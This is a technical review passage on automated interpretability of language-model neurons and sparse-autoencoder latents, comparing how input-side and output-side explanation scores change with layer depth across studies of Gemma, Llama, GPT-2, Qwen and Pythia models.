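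A single unit can both recognise a token and affect predictions. Voita and colleagues projected the output weights of their token detectors onto the vocabulary and found that over 80% pointed away from the tokens that triggered them. One detector in layer 5 activates on "weather", lowers the score of "weather" and raises the scores of "patterns" and "conditions", so even an early token neuron can favour plausible next words. Token detection also occurs in the last layer, where Elhage and colleagues' "stragglers" neuron activates on a particular token.

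Abstract units can be easy to describe. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons for places in Canada, in Japan and in Latin America, and "places in Canada" is a short description that covers many different words. A neuron that activates on five unrelated tokens is less abstract but needs a longer description. Units are often hard to explain because they respond to several unrelated things or require a combination of conditions in the text.

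An abstract unit's score also depends on the scoring method. The description "medical text" is enough to pick out the right passages in detection, but it doesn't help simulate which words in those passages activate the neuron most.

Results from Gemma 2 9B also give no sign that latents tied to tokens are easier to explain than more abstract ones. Liu and Deng found that few middle-layer latents are tied to a coherent group of tokens, yet Paulo and colleagues' detection and fuzzing scores are no lower in the middle layers than in later ones. The first layers have many token-related latents and the lowest scores. The two studies probably did not examine the same latents, because Liu and Deng may have used smaller dictionaries.

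## Explaining late units by their effect on the output

Many late units make particular next tokens more likely, but an explainer given only the texts that activate a unit has no direct information about this effect. Cunningham and colleagues suggested that this is one reason late latents are hard to explain. If they are right, explanations of a unit's effect on the output should succeed where explanations based on its inputs fail, and this should happen more often in late layers than in early ones.

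### A latent for words about reputation

Paulo and colleagues describe latent 157 in the layer 32 dictionary for Gemma 2 9B. When active, it causes the model to write words associated with reputation. Its input-side explanation has a detection score of only 0.6, lower than the scores of three-quarters of the latents in their main test set.

The latent activates where the next word is likely to concern reputation. Very different texts can lead up to such a word, such as a restaurant review or a report on a libel case. To describe those texts, an explainer has to approximate the model's computation up to layer 32. Paulo and colleagues expect this to get harder as models become more capable, while the effect on the output may stay simple.

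Knowing a late unit's effect on the output could also help explain which inputs activate it. The passages in a detection test usually continue after the activating token, so a scorer could check an explanation such as "just before a word about reputation" by reading the text that follows. A low detection score may therefore occur because the explainer missed the pattern, even if the pattern has a short description.

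### Intervention scoring

Paulo and colleagues' intervention score measures how well an explanation fits the change that a latent makes to the model's text. The model continues a prompt x twice, once normally (g) and once with the latent's activation raised (i). A scorer, which is another language model, then estimates how probable the explanation z is after each continuation. The score is the average difference between the log probabilities:

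S = E[log p(z | i) − log p(z | g)]

Suppose the scorer gives "words about reputation" a probability of 0.001 after the normal text and 0.01 after the altered text. The log probabilities differ by ln 10, or about 2.3. If the intervention doesn't change the text, the score is zero.

A strong enough intervention can make the model repeat one token indefinitely, and almost any unit would then be easy to explain. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare interventions of equal strength, which they define by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's normal next-token probabilities p and the altered ones p_I:

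σ = E[Σᵥ p(v) ln(p(v) / p_I(v))]

where the sum runs over all tokens v and the average is over prompts. For example, an intervention that raised the total probability of reputation words from 1% to 25%, and scaled down all other tokens equally, would have a strength of about 0.24. Equal strength matters especially when comparing layers, because the same increase in activation can change the output slightly at one depth and ruin it at another.

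The prompts for each latent were 40 passages of 64 tokens that activate it, each cut off at the first activating token. Llama 3.1 8B wrote an explanation from the tokens whose probability the intervention raised most on ten of these prompts. The same model then scored the explanation on continuations of up to eight tokens from the other 30 prompts.

This choice of prompts may understate the effect of latents like the "reputation" one. That latent activates where reputation words are already likely, so the normal continuations may contain them too, and the score measures only the additional effect.

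At layer 32, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. Many latents with poor input-side explanations had effects that were easy to describe. Explanations of these latents also scored higher than explanations paired with the wrong latents or explanations of random directions. This supports the idea that a unit can have a low input-side score because its effect on the output is easier to explain than the inputs that activate it. But the slight correlation leaves most of the variation in fuzzing scores unexplained.

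Results from one layer also can't show that the problem grows with depth. When Paulo and colleagues repeated the comparison in other layers, they found little correlation between intervention and fuzzing scores in the early layers, where intervention scores were low for nearly all latents. They also found little correlation in layer 41, the last layer, for reasons that are unclear. If output effects were the main cause of low fuzzing scores, we would expect to see the correlation there.

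### The share of output units that a decline would require

In Gemma 2 9B, intervention scores rise with depth, while detection and fuzzing scores stay roughly level after the first few layers. So late latents can have clearer effects on the output without noticeably lower input-side scores.

The flat profile is compatible with many output latents. Suppose that 30% of the latents in a late layer resemble the "reputation" latent and average 0.6 on detection, while the rest average 0.74. The layer's mean would be only 0.04 lower than without the output latents, hardly more than the chance difference between two layers in that study. A steep decline would need far more output latents or much lower scores.

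Neuron scores do decline with depth in GPT-2 XL, but output effects seem unlikely to explain much of the decline. Lad and colleagues counted prediction and suppression neurons as at most about 8% of a GPT-2 layer. If 8% of a layer's neurons scored zero and the others kept the network's average of about 0.15, the layer's mean would fall to 0.138. Neurons with broader effects on the output could add to the decline, but that breadth would also make them harder to describe by those effects.

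### Descriptions from activating texts and from promoted tokens

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of describing a unit. GPT-4o mini writes the description in all three, but from different evidence each time.

| Method | Evidence for the description |
| --- | --- |
| MaxAct | Texts that activate the unit most strongly |
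| VocabProj | The top and bottom 50 tokens when the unit's direction is projected onto the vocabulary |
| TokenChange | The top and bottom 20 tokens by average change in score when the unit's activation is set to a high value |

TokenChange runs the model on 32 random texts, so, unlike VocabProj, it accounts for what later layers do with the unit's output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also combined the methods, either by giving the explainer all the evidence at once (the raw ensemble) or by joining the finished descriptions.

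One latent in their paper shows why combining input and output descriptions might help. It activates mainly on sentences about business and finance, and it promotes words about war. A description of only its inputs or only its outputs would miss that the latent deals with trade wars and bidding wars.

Each description was tested against both the unit's inputs and its effect on the output. In the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro reads the description and writes five sentences that should activate the unit and five that shouldn't. A sentence's score is the unit's highest activation on any of its tokens, and the description passes if the sentences that should activate the unit have the higher average score.

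In the output test, the model continues three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", with the unit's activation set to two positive and two negative values, chosen to give KL divergences of 0.25 and 0.5. The researchers do the same for two other randomly chosen units, and GPT-4o mini has to pick which of the three sets of 12 texts matches the original unit's description. Guessing succeeds a third of the time. For one unit, described as "urgent global issues such as epidemics and invasions", the positive values produced texts about epidemics, a migration crisis and an invasion of worms in a barn, while the negative values produced unrelated sentences.

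Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared GPT-4o mini's choices with those of three graduate students on a sample of 100 units, and a statistical test supported using the model as a judge. They still describe the output test as fairly noisy.

### Results on both tests

In residual-stream dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, MaxAct descriptions passed the input test for about 57% of latents. On the output test, the pass rates were 49% for MaxAct, 57% for VocabProj and 55% for TokenChange. Ensembles improved on the best single method by 6 to 10 points on both tests. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also found that MaxAct did better on inputs and the other two methods did better on outputs in two other sets of units from Llama 3.1 8B models.

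The advantage on outputs is less consistent in the additional results. The table shows the percentage of latents that passed each test, with 95% margins of error of about 1 to 3 points.

| Dictionary | Test | MaxAct | VocabProj | TokenChange | Raw ensemble of all three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MLP | Input | 56.4 | 20.2 | 25.4 | 62.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MLP | Output | 49.6 | 48.2 | 53.1 | 51.6 |
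| GPT-2 small, residual stream | Input | 44.4 | 23.7 | 25.4 | 60.4 |
| GPT-2 small, residual stream | Output | 44.1 | 42.8 | 43.4 | 47.2 |
| GPT-2 small, MLP | Input | 39.7 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 50.2 |
| GPT-2 small, MLP | Output | 34.0 | 38.3 | 36.5 | 37.1 |

MaxAct did about as well as VocabProj on the output test in two of these three dictionaries, and far better on the input test in all three. For these latents, an explanation based on activating texts is at least as informative about the output as the projection is. That is hard to reconcile with a general claim that such explanations are wrong to focus on a unit's inputs instead of its effect on the output.

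Ensembles also raised the input scores, by as much as 16 points for GPT-2's residual-stream latents. This fits the idea that knowing a unit's output can help describe its input. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also suggest a less interesting reason: a longer description gives Gemini more words to use, and a single activating token can be enough to pass.

The input test is also lenient in a way that favors neurons over dictionary latents. A latent that stays at zero on all ten sentences fails, because neither group has the higher average. A neuron almost always has some activation, so one group nearly always has the higher average, and a useless description could pass about half the time. VocabProj's 71% for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is therefore much less impressive than it looks beside its 20% for the MLP latents.

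Some latents never activate on the sampled text, so depth profiles leave them out. Output-side methods can also describe these latents. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 of them from Gemma 2 2B and built prompts from their VocabProj and TokenChange results. These prompts activated 62% of the residual-stream latents but only 9% of the MLP ones. Most of the successful prompts were a single token after the beginning-of-text marker, so they don't show what ordinary text would activate the latents.

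### Changes in the gap between methods

Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled 40 latents per layer from each dictionary. At a pass rate near 50%, the margin of error for a single layer is about 15 points, so they report results for groups of layers. They note that VocabProj does worse on the output test in early layers and gradually improves with depth, as one would expect from a projection that skips the later layers.

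An improvement in VocabProj alone doesn't show that the gap between methods widens, because MaxAct descriptions might also match the output better in late layers, perhaps because late latents change the text in clearer ways. Gur-Arieh and colleagues don't claim that the gap grows, and their layer averages don't separate the two changes that the argument about late units depends on. Output-side descriptions have to get better with depth, and input-side ones have to get worse at describing inputs.

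He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on input-side descriptions in *SAEExplainer*. They trained a language model to explain a latent directly from its direction. They rewarded an explanation when another model could use it to write texts that strongly activate the latent. They then applied Gur-Arieh and colleagues' tests at five depths of Gemma 2 9B, from 10% to 90% of the way through the network.

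Both pass rates were highest at 30% depth and fell at 50%. The input pass rate then recovered and stayed above 80% at 70% and 90% depth, while the output pass rate kept falling, to its lowest value at 90%.

The high input pass rate suggests that a good explainer can still describe the inputs of most late latents in this model, at least well enough to pass a lenient test. The falling output pass rate suggests that these descriptions increasingly miss what the latents do. Late latents therefore seem to need a separate description of their effects, but this doesn't explain why input-side scores fall in other studies. He, Zhao and colleagues didn't test an explainer trained on output effects, so it is unclear whether one would have reversed the fall in the output pass rate.

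The choice of projection could also affect scores in early layers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared several versions of VocabProj and chose the one that projects a latent's output direction onto the unembedding matrix, because it had the best average input scores. This choice puts VocabProj at a particular disadvantage on input scores in the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, where Liu and Deng found many latents tied to input tokens but hardly any tied to output tokens.

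### Input and output latents in Gemma 2

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured latents' inputs and outputs without written explanations. They wanted to find latents suitable for steering, which means raising a latent's activation to push the model's text towards a concept. For each latent, they compared the 20 highest-scoring tokens in its vocabulary projection with both its inputs and its effects on the output.

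The input score uses T, the set of tokens on which the latent is most active in up to 100 texts:

S_in = |T ∩ ℓ| / |T|

For the output score, they ran the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and added a large amount to the latent's activation. They then took the token in ℓ that ranked highest among the model's predictions, with rank r and probability p in a vocabulary of size |V|:

P = (1 − r/|V|) · p

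S_out = P(with intervention) − P(without)

They scored 100 random latents from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of each network, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. Both were low in the middle. In the last third, input scores dropped to near zero and output scores rose. Few latents scored high on both.

This is the clearest published evidence that latents change from input-like to output-like with depth, and it covers every layer. However, neither score measures how easy a latent is to describe. Arad and colleagues' examples show the difference:

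| Latent | Top projected tokens | Input score | Output score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layer 8, number 9508 | Forms of "primary" | 0.822 | 0.000005 |
| Layer 22, number 8827 | Forms of "hair" | 0 | 0.808 |

With strong steering, the layer 8 latent makes the model write "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary". That effect is easy to explain, but it adds little to the output score because "school" apparently isn't among the tokens that produce a high score. Similarly, the layer 22 latent's input score of zero means only that it isn't most active on the projected tokens. It might activate on words that usually precede "hair", a pattern that would be easy to describe.

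Some latents combine the two roles. A latent in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B has "contact" as its top projected token, with an input score of 0.867 and an output score of 0.215. Steering with it makes the model write "lenses". A detector for "contact" can thus help predict the next word, much like the "weather" neuron that Voita and colleagues found.

The high input scores in early layers probably also depend on the model. Gemma 2 uses one matrix for input and output tokens, so projecting an early latent onto the output vocabulary can reveal the input tokens that activate it. In Llama 3.1 8B, the same projection would often miss these tokens, as VocabProj does, so input scores could be low in the layers where Gemma 2's are high.

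Arad and colleagues added each latent at ten times the activation of the prompt's most active latent, whereas Paulo and colleagues adjusted their interventions to a fixed KL divergence. For the "hair" latent, a score of 0.808 means that one token received at least 81% of the probability. If that token was very unlikely before and all others shrank by the same factor, the KL divergence would be about 1.7. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found more degenerate text even at a divergence of 1. If these additions change the output more in some layers than in others, the output scores partly reflect the strength of the intervention. That probably doesn't fully explain the rise with depth, since Paulo and colleagues also found a rise at matched strengths.

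### Differences between latents in the same layer

Depth is only a rough guide to whether a latent affects the output in an easily recognisable way. Arad and colleagues steered with latents from only the later layers, starting at layer 16 in the 2B model and layer 24 in the 9B model. The generated texts contained an average of about 0.8 of the latent's projected tokens. Keeping only latents with high output scores raised this average to between 1.1 and 1.4, while discarding the same number at random made no significant difference.

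This test is partly circular, because the output score and the measure of success both depend on the same list of tokens. Arad and colleagues therefore also used AxBench, a steering benchmark that rates whether a text expresses a given concept, reads fluently and follows instructions. Keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the mean rating from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. In Wang and colleagues' tests on three models, selecting latents by output score raised steering scores from 0.13–0.17 to 0.23–0.29.

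The gain at layer 20, in the middle of the network, shows that useful output latents aren't limited to the last layers. The gain at layer 31 shows that a late layer also contains many latents that steer poorly, so an explanation method that treated every late unit as an output unit would misdescribe some of them.

*SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) partly builds this assumption into its pipeline. It tells the explainer how deep each latent is and that late latents tend to shape next-token predictions. It treats this as a soft expectation and also supplies activating texts and the tokens that the latent promotes. For output latents, it asks for names such as "Say X" or "Don't Say X". Scores from such a pipeline would be hard to use as evidence of how interpretability changes with depth. If a late latent's explanation names only the word it promotes, its fuzzing score could be low because of the instructions,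 even if the latent's inputs are easy to describe.

### Effects that pass through later layers

Depth also complicates output-side scores. In Gemma 2 9B, a change at layer 40 passes through one more layer before the model makes its prediction, while a change at layer 2 passes through 39. Those 39 layers may combine the early latent's signal with information from other positions, use it only in certain contexts, or partly cancel it. An early latent could also affect many later ones, each with a different effect on the output.

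Paulo and colleagues attribute the rise in intervention scores to later latents being closer to the output. Distance can't be the whole explanation, since random directions had effects without a clear interpretation even in late layers. But distance could still lower the scores of early latents even when their role in the network is simple. For example, a latent that activates on "primary" has a clear function at its own layer, but its effect on the next eight tokens depends on how later layers process that information.

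Matching the KL divergence equalises how much the next-token probabilities change, but not how many different things change between the latent and the output. The unusual prompts used in some tests, such as "I think" and "In my experience,", add to the difficulty, because an early latent may affect the output only when certain words are present that these prompts lack.

Low scores for explanations of early units' effects on the output may also reflect how well the explainer works. In *From Input to Output*, explanations' output scores initially averaged 0.230 at layer 0 of a Gemma model and 0.468 at layer 24, but repeated refinement raised these averages to 0.682 and 0.697.

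## Refining explanations at five depths of Gemma 2 2B

The output scores that nearly converged come from DAFI, an agent built on a language model. DAFI explains a latent, tests the explanation and revises it for up to ten rounds. *From Input to Output* reports scores for DAFI's first and final explanations of 250 latents in Gemma 2 2B, 50 each from layers 0, 6, 12, 18 and 24. Comparing the two sets of scores can show how much of a difference between layers comes from weak first explanations.

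### Scores for inputs, outputs and the link between them

DAFI produces three descriptions of each latent. For one latent in layer 12, the input description is tourism, the output description is destinations such as Malibu and Kauai, and the third description links the two by stating that mentions of tourism push the model towards particular destinations. In the main experiment, the first descriptions draw on activating texts from Neuronpedia. DeepSeek-V4-Pro writes and revises all three descriptions and does most of the judging.

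To test an input description, the language model writes two sets of prompts. Positive prompts fit the description and should activate the latent, while boundary prompts are close in meaning but fall outside the description. Activation coverage, A, is the share of positive prompts on which the latent's activation exceeds a threshold τ. Boundary rejection, R, is the share of boundary prompts on which it stays at or below τ. The Input score is their harmonic mean:

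S_in = 2AR / (A + R)

Suppose a latent activates on all citrus fruit. The description "fruit" is too broad and lowers coverage, because prompts about apples don't activate the latent. The description "lemons" is too narrow and lowers rejection, because a boundary prompt about limes does activate it. With perfect coverage and a rejection of 0.5, the Input score is 0.67, lower than the ordinary average of 0.75.

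To test an output description, DAFI amplifies the latent in texts that activate it, normally at the token where it is most active. It records the change Δ(v) in the logit of each possible next token v and keeps the 30 largest increases and 30 largest decreases. A language model then marks which of these tokens match the description:

S_out = (sum of matching increases − sum of matching decreases) / sum of all increases

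For example, suppose a latent raises "cute" by 3, "lovely" by 2 and "table" by 1, and lowers "fierce" by 1.5. The description "affectionate words" matches "cute" and "lovely" and scores 5/6, or 0.83. "Words for an animal's character" also matches "fierce", so it scores 3.5/6, or 0.58.

The Functional score is a language model's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the evidence supports the proposed link. A latent passes overall if coverage and rejection are both at least 0.8, the Output score is at least 0.5, and the Functional score is at least 4.

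### Scores before and after refinement

The table gives each layer's averages for the first and final explanations. The Input scores follow from the averages for coverage and rejection.

| Layer | Activation coverage | Boundary rejection | Input score | Output score | Functional score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.920 → 0.960 | 0.936 → 0.960 | 0.93 → 0.96 | 0.230 → 0.682 | 2.92 → 3.94 |
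| 6 | 0.844 → 0.952 | 0.788 → 0.920 | 0.82 → 0.94 | 0.313 → 0.714 | 2.72 → 3.86 |
| 12 | 0.840 → 0.948 | 0.804 → 0.900 | 0.82 → 0.92 | 0.276 → 0.664 | 2.94 → 3.92 |
| 18 | 0.864 → 0.904 | 0.748 → 0.908 | 0.80 → 0.91 | 0.338 → 0.719 | 2.62 → 3.94 |
| 24 | 0.864 → 0.940 | 0.736 → 0.940 | 0.79 → 0.94 | 0.468 → 0.697 | 3.68 → 4.28 |

The first explanations have an Input score 0.13 lower at layer 24 than at layer 0, and most of that drop occurs by layer 6. Boundary rejection accounts for most of the 0.13 difference. At layer 24, 26% of the boundary prompts activated the latent, compared with 6% at layer 0, so the first explanations of late latents often excluded texts that do activate them. After refinement, the shares were 6% at layer 24 and 4% at layer 0, and the Input scores differed by only 0.02.

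Output scores initially differed in the opposite direction, with layer 24 ahead by 0.24, but refinement reduced that lead to 0.015. Rewriting the descriptions shouldn't have brought the layers' scores so close together if no short description could capture the inputs of late latents or the effects of early ones. This suggests that much of the initial difference came from the first explanations.

A comparison on 100 of the latents supports this reading. DAFI started either from Neuronpedia's texts or from a scan that placed nearly every token in the vocabulary directly after the beginning-of-text marker. The first explanations had an Input score of 82.1% with the texts and 72.7% with the scan. The latents were the same, so the 9.4-point difference had to come from the evidence and the explanations. Refinement cut this difference to 2.9 points.

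DAFI requested further scans for only five of the 100 latents, all in layer 18. One of them activates on words such as "soundness" and "flawless" after "Despite", but no token activated it in the initial scan. A procedure with a fixed set of examples might miss what activates such a latent, even if the latent ends up with a high score.

With 50 latents per layer, chance could explain some of the differences. The averages for coverage and rejection are all multiples of 1/250, which is consistent with five prompts of each type per latent. At this sample size, the 95% margin of error is at most 0.14 for the initial difference of 0.20 in boundary rejection and at most 0.09 for the final difference of 0.02, so a modest difference between layers could remain.

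### Retries and changing tests

DAFI revises its explanations to improve the same scores that the table reports. When an input description fails, the agent can rewrite both the description and the prompts. It stops once everything passes and keeps the best round. Suppose a description is correct for 70% of the prompts written for it. With five prompts of each type, it would reach 0.8 on both coverage and rejection 28% of the time. Given three attempts with new prompts, it would do so at least once 63% of the time, even if the description didn't improve. Late latents more often start with failing input descriptions, so they get more retries, and this alone would narrow the difference between layers.

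Retries are unlikely to account for all of the improvement. DAFI stores advice from successful revisions and uses it on later latents. On 50 held-out latents, advice from 120 others raised the overall pass rate from 58% to 92% and reduced the average number of rounds from 4.00 to 2.42. However, some of the advice is about which contexts and intervention settings to use, so it may make the tests more likely to succeed as well as improve the descriptions. Scoring the first and final explanations on prompts the agent had never used would separate these effects.

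The threshold τ can also vary, because DAFI recomputes it for each description. A latent's first and final descriptions may therefore have different thresholds.

The Input score also doesn't test whether a description is complete, because the language model writes every test prompt from the description. For example, the 45 stored activating texts for one latent in layer 18 are mostly about the English token "the", but the vocabulary scan also found related forms in other languages. The description "Italian prepositional articles such as nel, nella, nei, and nelle" got perfect coverage and rejection even though it leaves out "the". That omission would have counted as missed activations in Huang and colleagues' audit of GPT-2 XL.

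Negative examples from another source would make the test harder. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025), which inspired DAFI's boundary test, uses similarity to find close negative sentences. It reports that these sentences disprove explanations more effectively and expose biases in existing methods. But negative examples alone can't show what a description leaves out, so testing completeness also requires activating texts that the explainer hasn't seen.

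After a low Output score, DAFI can change the prompts and the position and strength of the intervention. This is useful if an early latent affects the next token only in certain contexts, but the final score may then rest on different evidence from the initial one. The similar final Output scores at layers 0 and 24 show that DAFI usually found conditions in which it could describe the effect, but the effects may not be equally clear in ordinary text.

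### Checks by another model and by people

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rescored the eligible output descriptions and links from the final results for the 250 latents. It received the same evidence as DeepSeek-V4-Pro but not the original scores. The two models agreed on whether an explanation passed in 87.1% of cases for the Output score and 80.4% for the Functional score. This agreement makes it less likely that DeepSeek-V4-Pro was lenient towards its own writing.

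The check doesn't cover the Input score, on which the first explanations scored lower with depth. Real activations determine coverage and rejection, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro writes the prompts, and a different model might write harder ones. The agreement figures combine all five layers and cover only the final results, so they can't show whether the narrowing depends on the judge.

Two of the paper's authors rated 40 latents without seeing the automated scores or each other's ratings. Their ratings of the link between input and output had rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with the Functional score, which differs little between layers 0 and 18. They also rated how well the input and output descriptions fitted, but the paper compares only the link ratings with automated scores. The comparison therefore supports the Functional scores more than the claim that late-layer inputs became as easy to describe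 as early-layer ones.

### Output descriptions compared with TokenChange

*From Input to Output* also compares DAFI with TokenChange, which describes a latent from the tokens whose scores change when that latent is amplified. Both methods described the same 100 latents, 20 per layer. The table gives each method's average Output scores.

| Layer | TokenChange | DAFI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.108 | 0.637 |
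| 6 | 0.270 | 0.651 |
| 12 | 0.194 | 0.617 |
| 18 | 0.355 | 0.696 |
| 24 | 0.461 | 0.733 |

TokenChange's score rises by 0.35 from layer 0 to layer 24, and DAFI's by 0.10. DAFI's advantage in early layers may come partly from using activating texts, as the Output score does, whereas Gur-Arieh and colleagues' TokenChange uses random texts.

The Output score also changed during development. The final version calibrates the intervention for each latent, partly to correct for drift between layers. This can't explain the whole convergence, because the first explanations' scores still differed by 0.24 between layers 0 and 24 under the same scoring protocol.

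### Other models and other iterative explainers

DAFI's scores varied more with depth in Qwen3-1.7B than in Gemma. The researchers sampled 20 latents from each of layers 0, 7, 14, 21 and 27 and gave the agent the advice it had stored from Gemma. Input scores were 0.88, 0.69, 0.71, 0.78 and 0.92, so they were highest in the first and last layers sampled. Output scores ranged from 0.327 at layer 7 to 0.605 at layer 27. The agent averaged about 1.5 rounds per latent, half as many as in Gemma, so more refinement might have reduced these differences.

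*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides a more direct comparison because one of its three models is also Gemma 2 2B with dictionaries of about 16,000 latents. Its agent proposes several explanations, writes texts to test them, and revises or rejects them according to the latent's activations. Generative accuracy is the share of new sentences, written from the explanation, that activate the latent to at least about half the maximum it reaches in ten strongly activating texts. Predictive accuracy is a simulation score on texts that the explainer hasn't seen. The table compares one-shot explanations with refined ones.

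| Model | Measure | Layer 3 | Layer 23 | Layer 3's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | Generative | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.28 → 0.56 | 0.47 → 0.41 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Predictive | 0.68 → 0.83 | 0.64 → 0.67 | 0.04 → 0.16 |
| Qwen3-4B | Generative | 0.22 → 0.54 | 0.09 → 0.28 | 0.13 → 0.26 |
| Qwen3-4B | Predictive | 0.68 → 0.72 | 0.65 → 0.67 | 0.03 → 0.05 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Generative | 0.26 → 0.59 | 0.12 → 0.67 | 0.14 → −0.08 |
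| GPT-OSS-20B | Predictive | 0.62 → 0.80 | 0.52 → 0.68 | 0.10 → 0.12 |

Refinement helped at both depths, but it removed the early layer's lead only for generative accuracy in GPT-OSS-20B. With 10 latents per layer, most of these differences could be due to chance. The large lead in generative accuracy in Gemma 2 2B is an exception, and it remained after refinement.

The different scoring rules may explain why DAFI closed a gap in this model that SAGE left open. DAFI reports that SAGE's refined explanations averaged 78.3% on DAFI's own Input score, while DAFI's unrefined explanations averaged 82.1% on what appear to be the same 100 latents. Refined explanations therefore don't do better on every measure, and gains on the measure that guides an agent may overstate the general improvement.

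Comparing several refined explanations with one original can also exaggerate progress. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) ranked the original explanation alongside those from up to four rounds of refinement. A refined explanation ranked first for 64% to 83% of latents, depending on the language model. But if four refined explanations and the original were equally good, a refined one would rank first 80% of the time by chance.

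There is some evidence that further experiments improve explanations of difficult latents. In *Multi-shot AutoInterp*, Maher, Schrader and Ayonrinde (2026) report 7.7% greater prediction accuracy than existing methods on hard-to-interpret latents. They argue that some latents seem uninterpretable only because researchers try to explain them in a single attempt. If such latents are more common in late layers, one-shot methods would make the decline in interpretability scores with depth look steeper than it is.

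In a LessWrong post, Parkhamchuk and Payne found no such gain at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. On 27 latents, explanations from their refining agent scored 80.9% on detection and 76.5% on fuzzing, while one-shot explanations from EleutherAI's pipeline scored 85.1% and 78.8%. The agent could see its scores, and for one latent it tried 45 rewordings, trying to gain 2%, without running new experiments. Explanations by human experts scored 58.0% and 58.9%, although Parkhamchuk and Payne considered them more accurate and complete.

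The best score from any of the three methods averaged 91.6% for latents with at least half their activations on one token, and 76.7% for latents whose activations were spread more widely, with less than a tenth on any token. Each group had only five latents. If late layers contain more latents with widely spread activations, their scores could stay lower even after an agent refines the explanations.

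## Untrained networks and matched samples as tests of a depth trend

Better explanations can narrow the difference in scores between layers, but they can't show whether the remaining difference comes from what the network learned. One test is to run the same pipeline on a network with random weights. If its scores also fall with depth, a fall in the trained network may not reflect anything it learned. Another test is to compare layers using equally sparse dictionaries and latents that activate equally often, so that depth is the main difference left.

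### Pythia models with random weights

Heap and colleagues trained dictionaries on five versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The versions differ in their weights and in their token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input.

| Version | Weights | Token embeddings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Noise with each trained matrix's mean and variance | Trained |
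| Re-randomised throughout | Noise with each trained matrix's mean and variance | Noise with the trained mean and variance |
| Step 0 | The model's own starting weights | The model's own starting embeddings |
| Noise control | Trained | A new random vector each time a token occurs |

Unlike the other untrained versions, which give each word one fixed vector, the noise control gives a word a different vector each time it appears, so a latent can't learn to recognise it.

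Each dictionary has 64 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions, and keeps the 32 largest activations on each token. Heap and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B to explain 100 latents per dictionary and to score the explanations by fuzzing and detection. They report the scores as AUROC, the probability that the scorer is more confident about a random positive item than about a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

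Scores fell with depth in both the trained and randomised versions of the models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, but neither version of the 1-billion-parameter model showed an overall decline. The fuzzing scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped in the largest model, while the noise control stayed near chance. Training made more difference in the smallest models, where the randomised versions scored relatively low.

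Cunningham and colleagues also found that scores fell with depth in Pythia-70M, but their late dictionaries may have been less sparse than their early ones. Heap and colleagues used dictionaries with an L0 of 32 at every layer, and scores still fell. Scores can therefore decline with depth in this model without a difference in L0, though such a difference may have made the decline in Cunningham and colleagues' study steeper.

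The decline in the randomised versions is harder to explain by the complexity of the concepts that late latents represent. A random network has learned no concepts, so its decline must come from the architecture, the dictionaries or the scoring. For example, random attention layers add a mixture of other tokens' vectors at each position, which could gradually make the current token harder to recover.

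It's tempting to subtract the untrained profile from the trained one and treat the remainder as the effect of training:

E(ℓ) = S_trained(ℓ) − S_random(ℓ)

Subtracting the random network's score from the trained network's is valid only if whatever lowers the random network's scores lowers the trained network's scores by the same amount. Suppose the trained network's scores fall from 0.90 to 0.75 between two layers and the random network's fall from 0.85 to 0.70. The difference, E, is 0.05 at both layers, so training appears to have no effect on the trend. But the two drops could have different causes. The trained network's late latents might depend more on context, while the random network's might be noisier versions of its early ones.

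### Token entropy separates trained from random networks

To see whether the latents themselves differ, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation spreads over different tokens. If p(v) is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token v in its most activating texts, the entropy is

H = −Σᵥ p(v) ln p(v)

A latent that activates on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that activates equally on four tokens has an entropy of ln 4, about 1.39. The published values seem to be on a different scale, since latents in the noise control activate on a wide mix of tokens but have entropies of only about 0.6.

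Entropy rises with depth in the trained models. It is generally lower in the randomised models, whose latents don't become more complex in later layers. In the smaller models, scores fall similarly with depth in the trained and randomised versions, but the late latents are of different kinds, so a similar decline doesn't imply a shared cause.

Heap and colleagues also show two randomly sampled latents from every fourth layer of the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model, with these scores and entropies:

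| Layer | Fuzzing scores (AUROC) | Token entropies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.96, 0.97 | 0.01, 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.99, 0.84 | 0.10, 0.23 |
| 8 | 0.80, 0.96 | 0.10, 0.06 |
| 12 | 0.84, 0.97 | 0.44, 0.16 |
| 16 | 0.96, 0.87 | 0.41, 0.54 |
| 20 | 0.90, 0.77 | 0.64, 0.43 |
| 24 | 0.70, 0.80 | 0.74, 0.45 |
| 28 | 0.71, 0.63 | 0.42, 0.48 |

The eight latents from layers 16 to 28 average 0.79 on fuzzing, compared with 0.92 for the eight from layers 0 to 12. With so few latents, the margin of error on that difference is about 0.10. Entropy is also higher in the later group, but high entropy doesn't always mean a low score. One latent from layer 20 activates on parts of surnames, such as "Dun" in "Dunham". It has an entropy of 0.64 and still scores 0.90, because "surnames" is a short description that covers many tokens.

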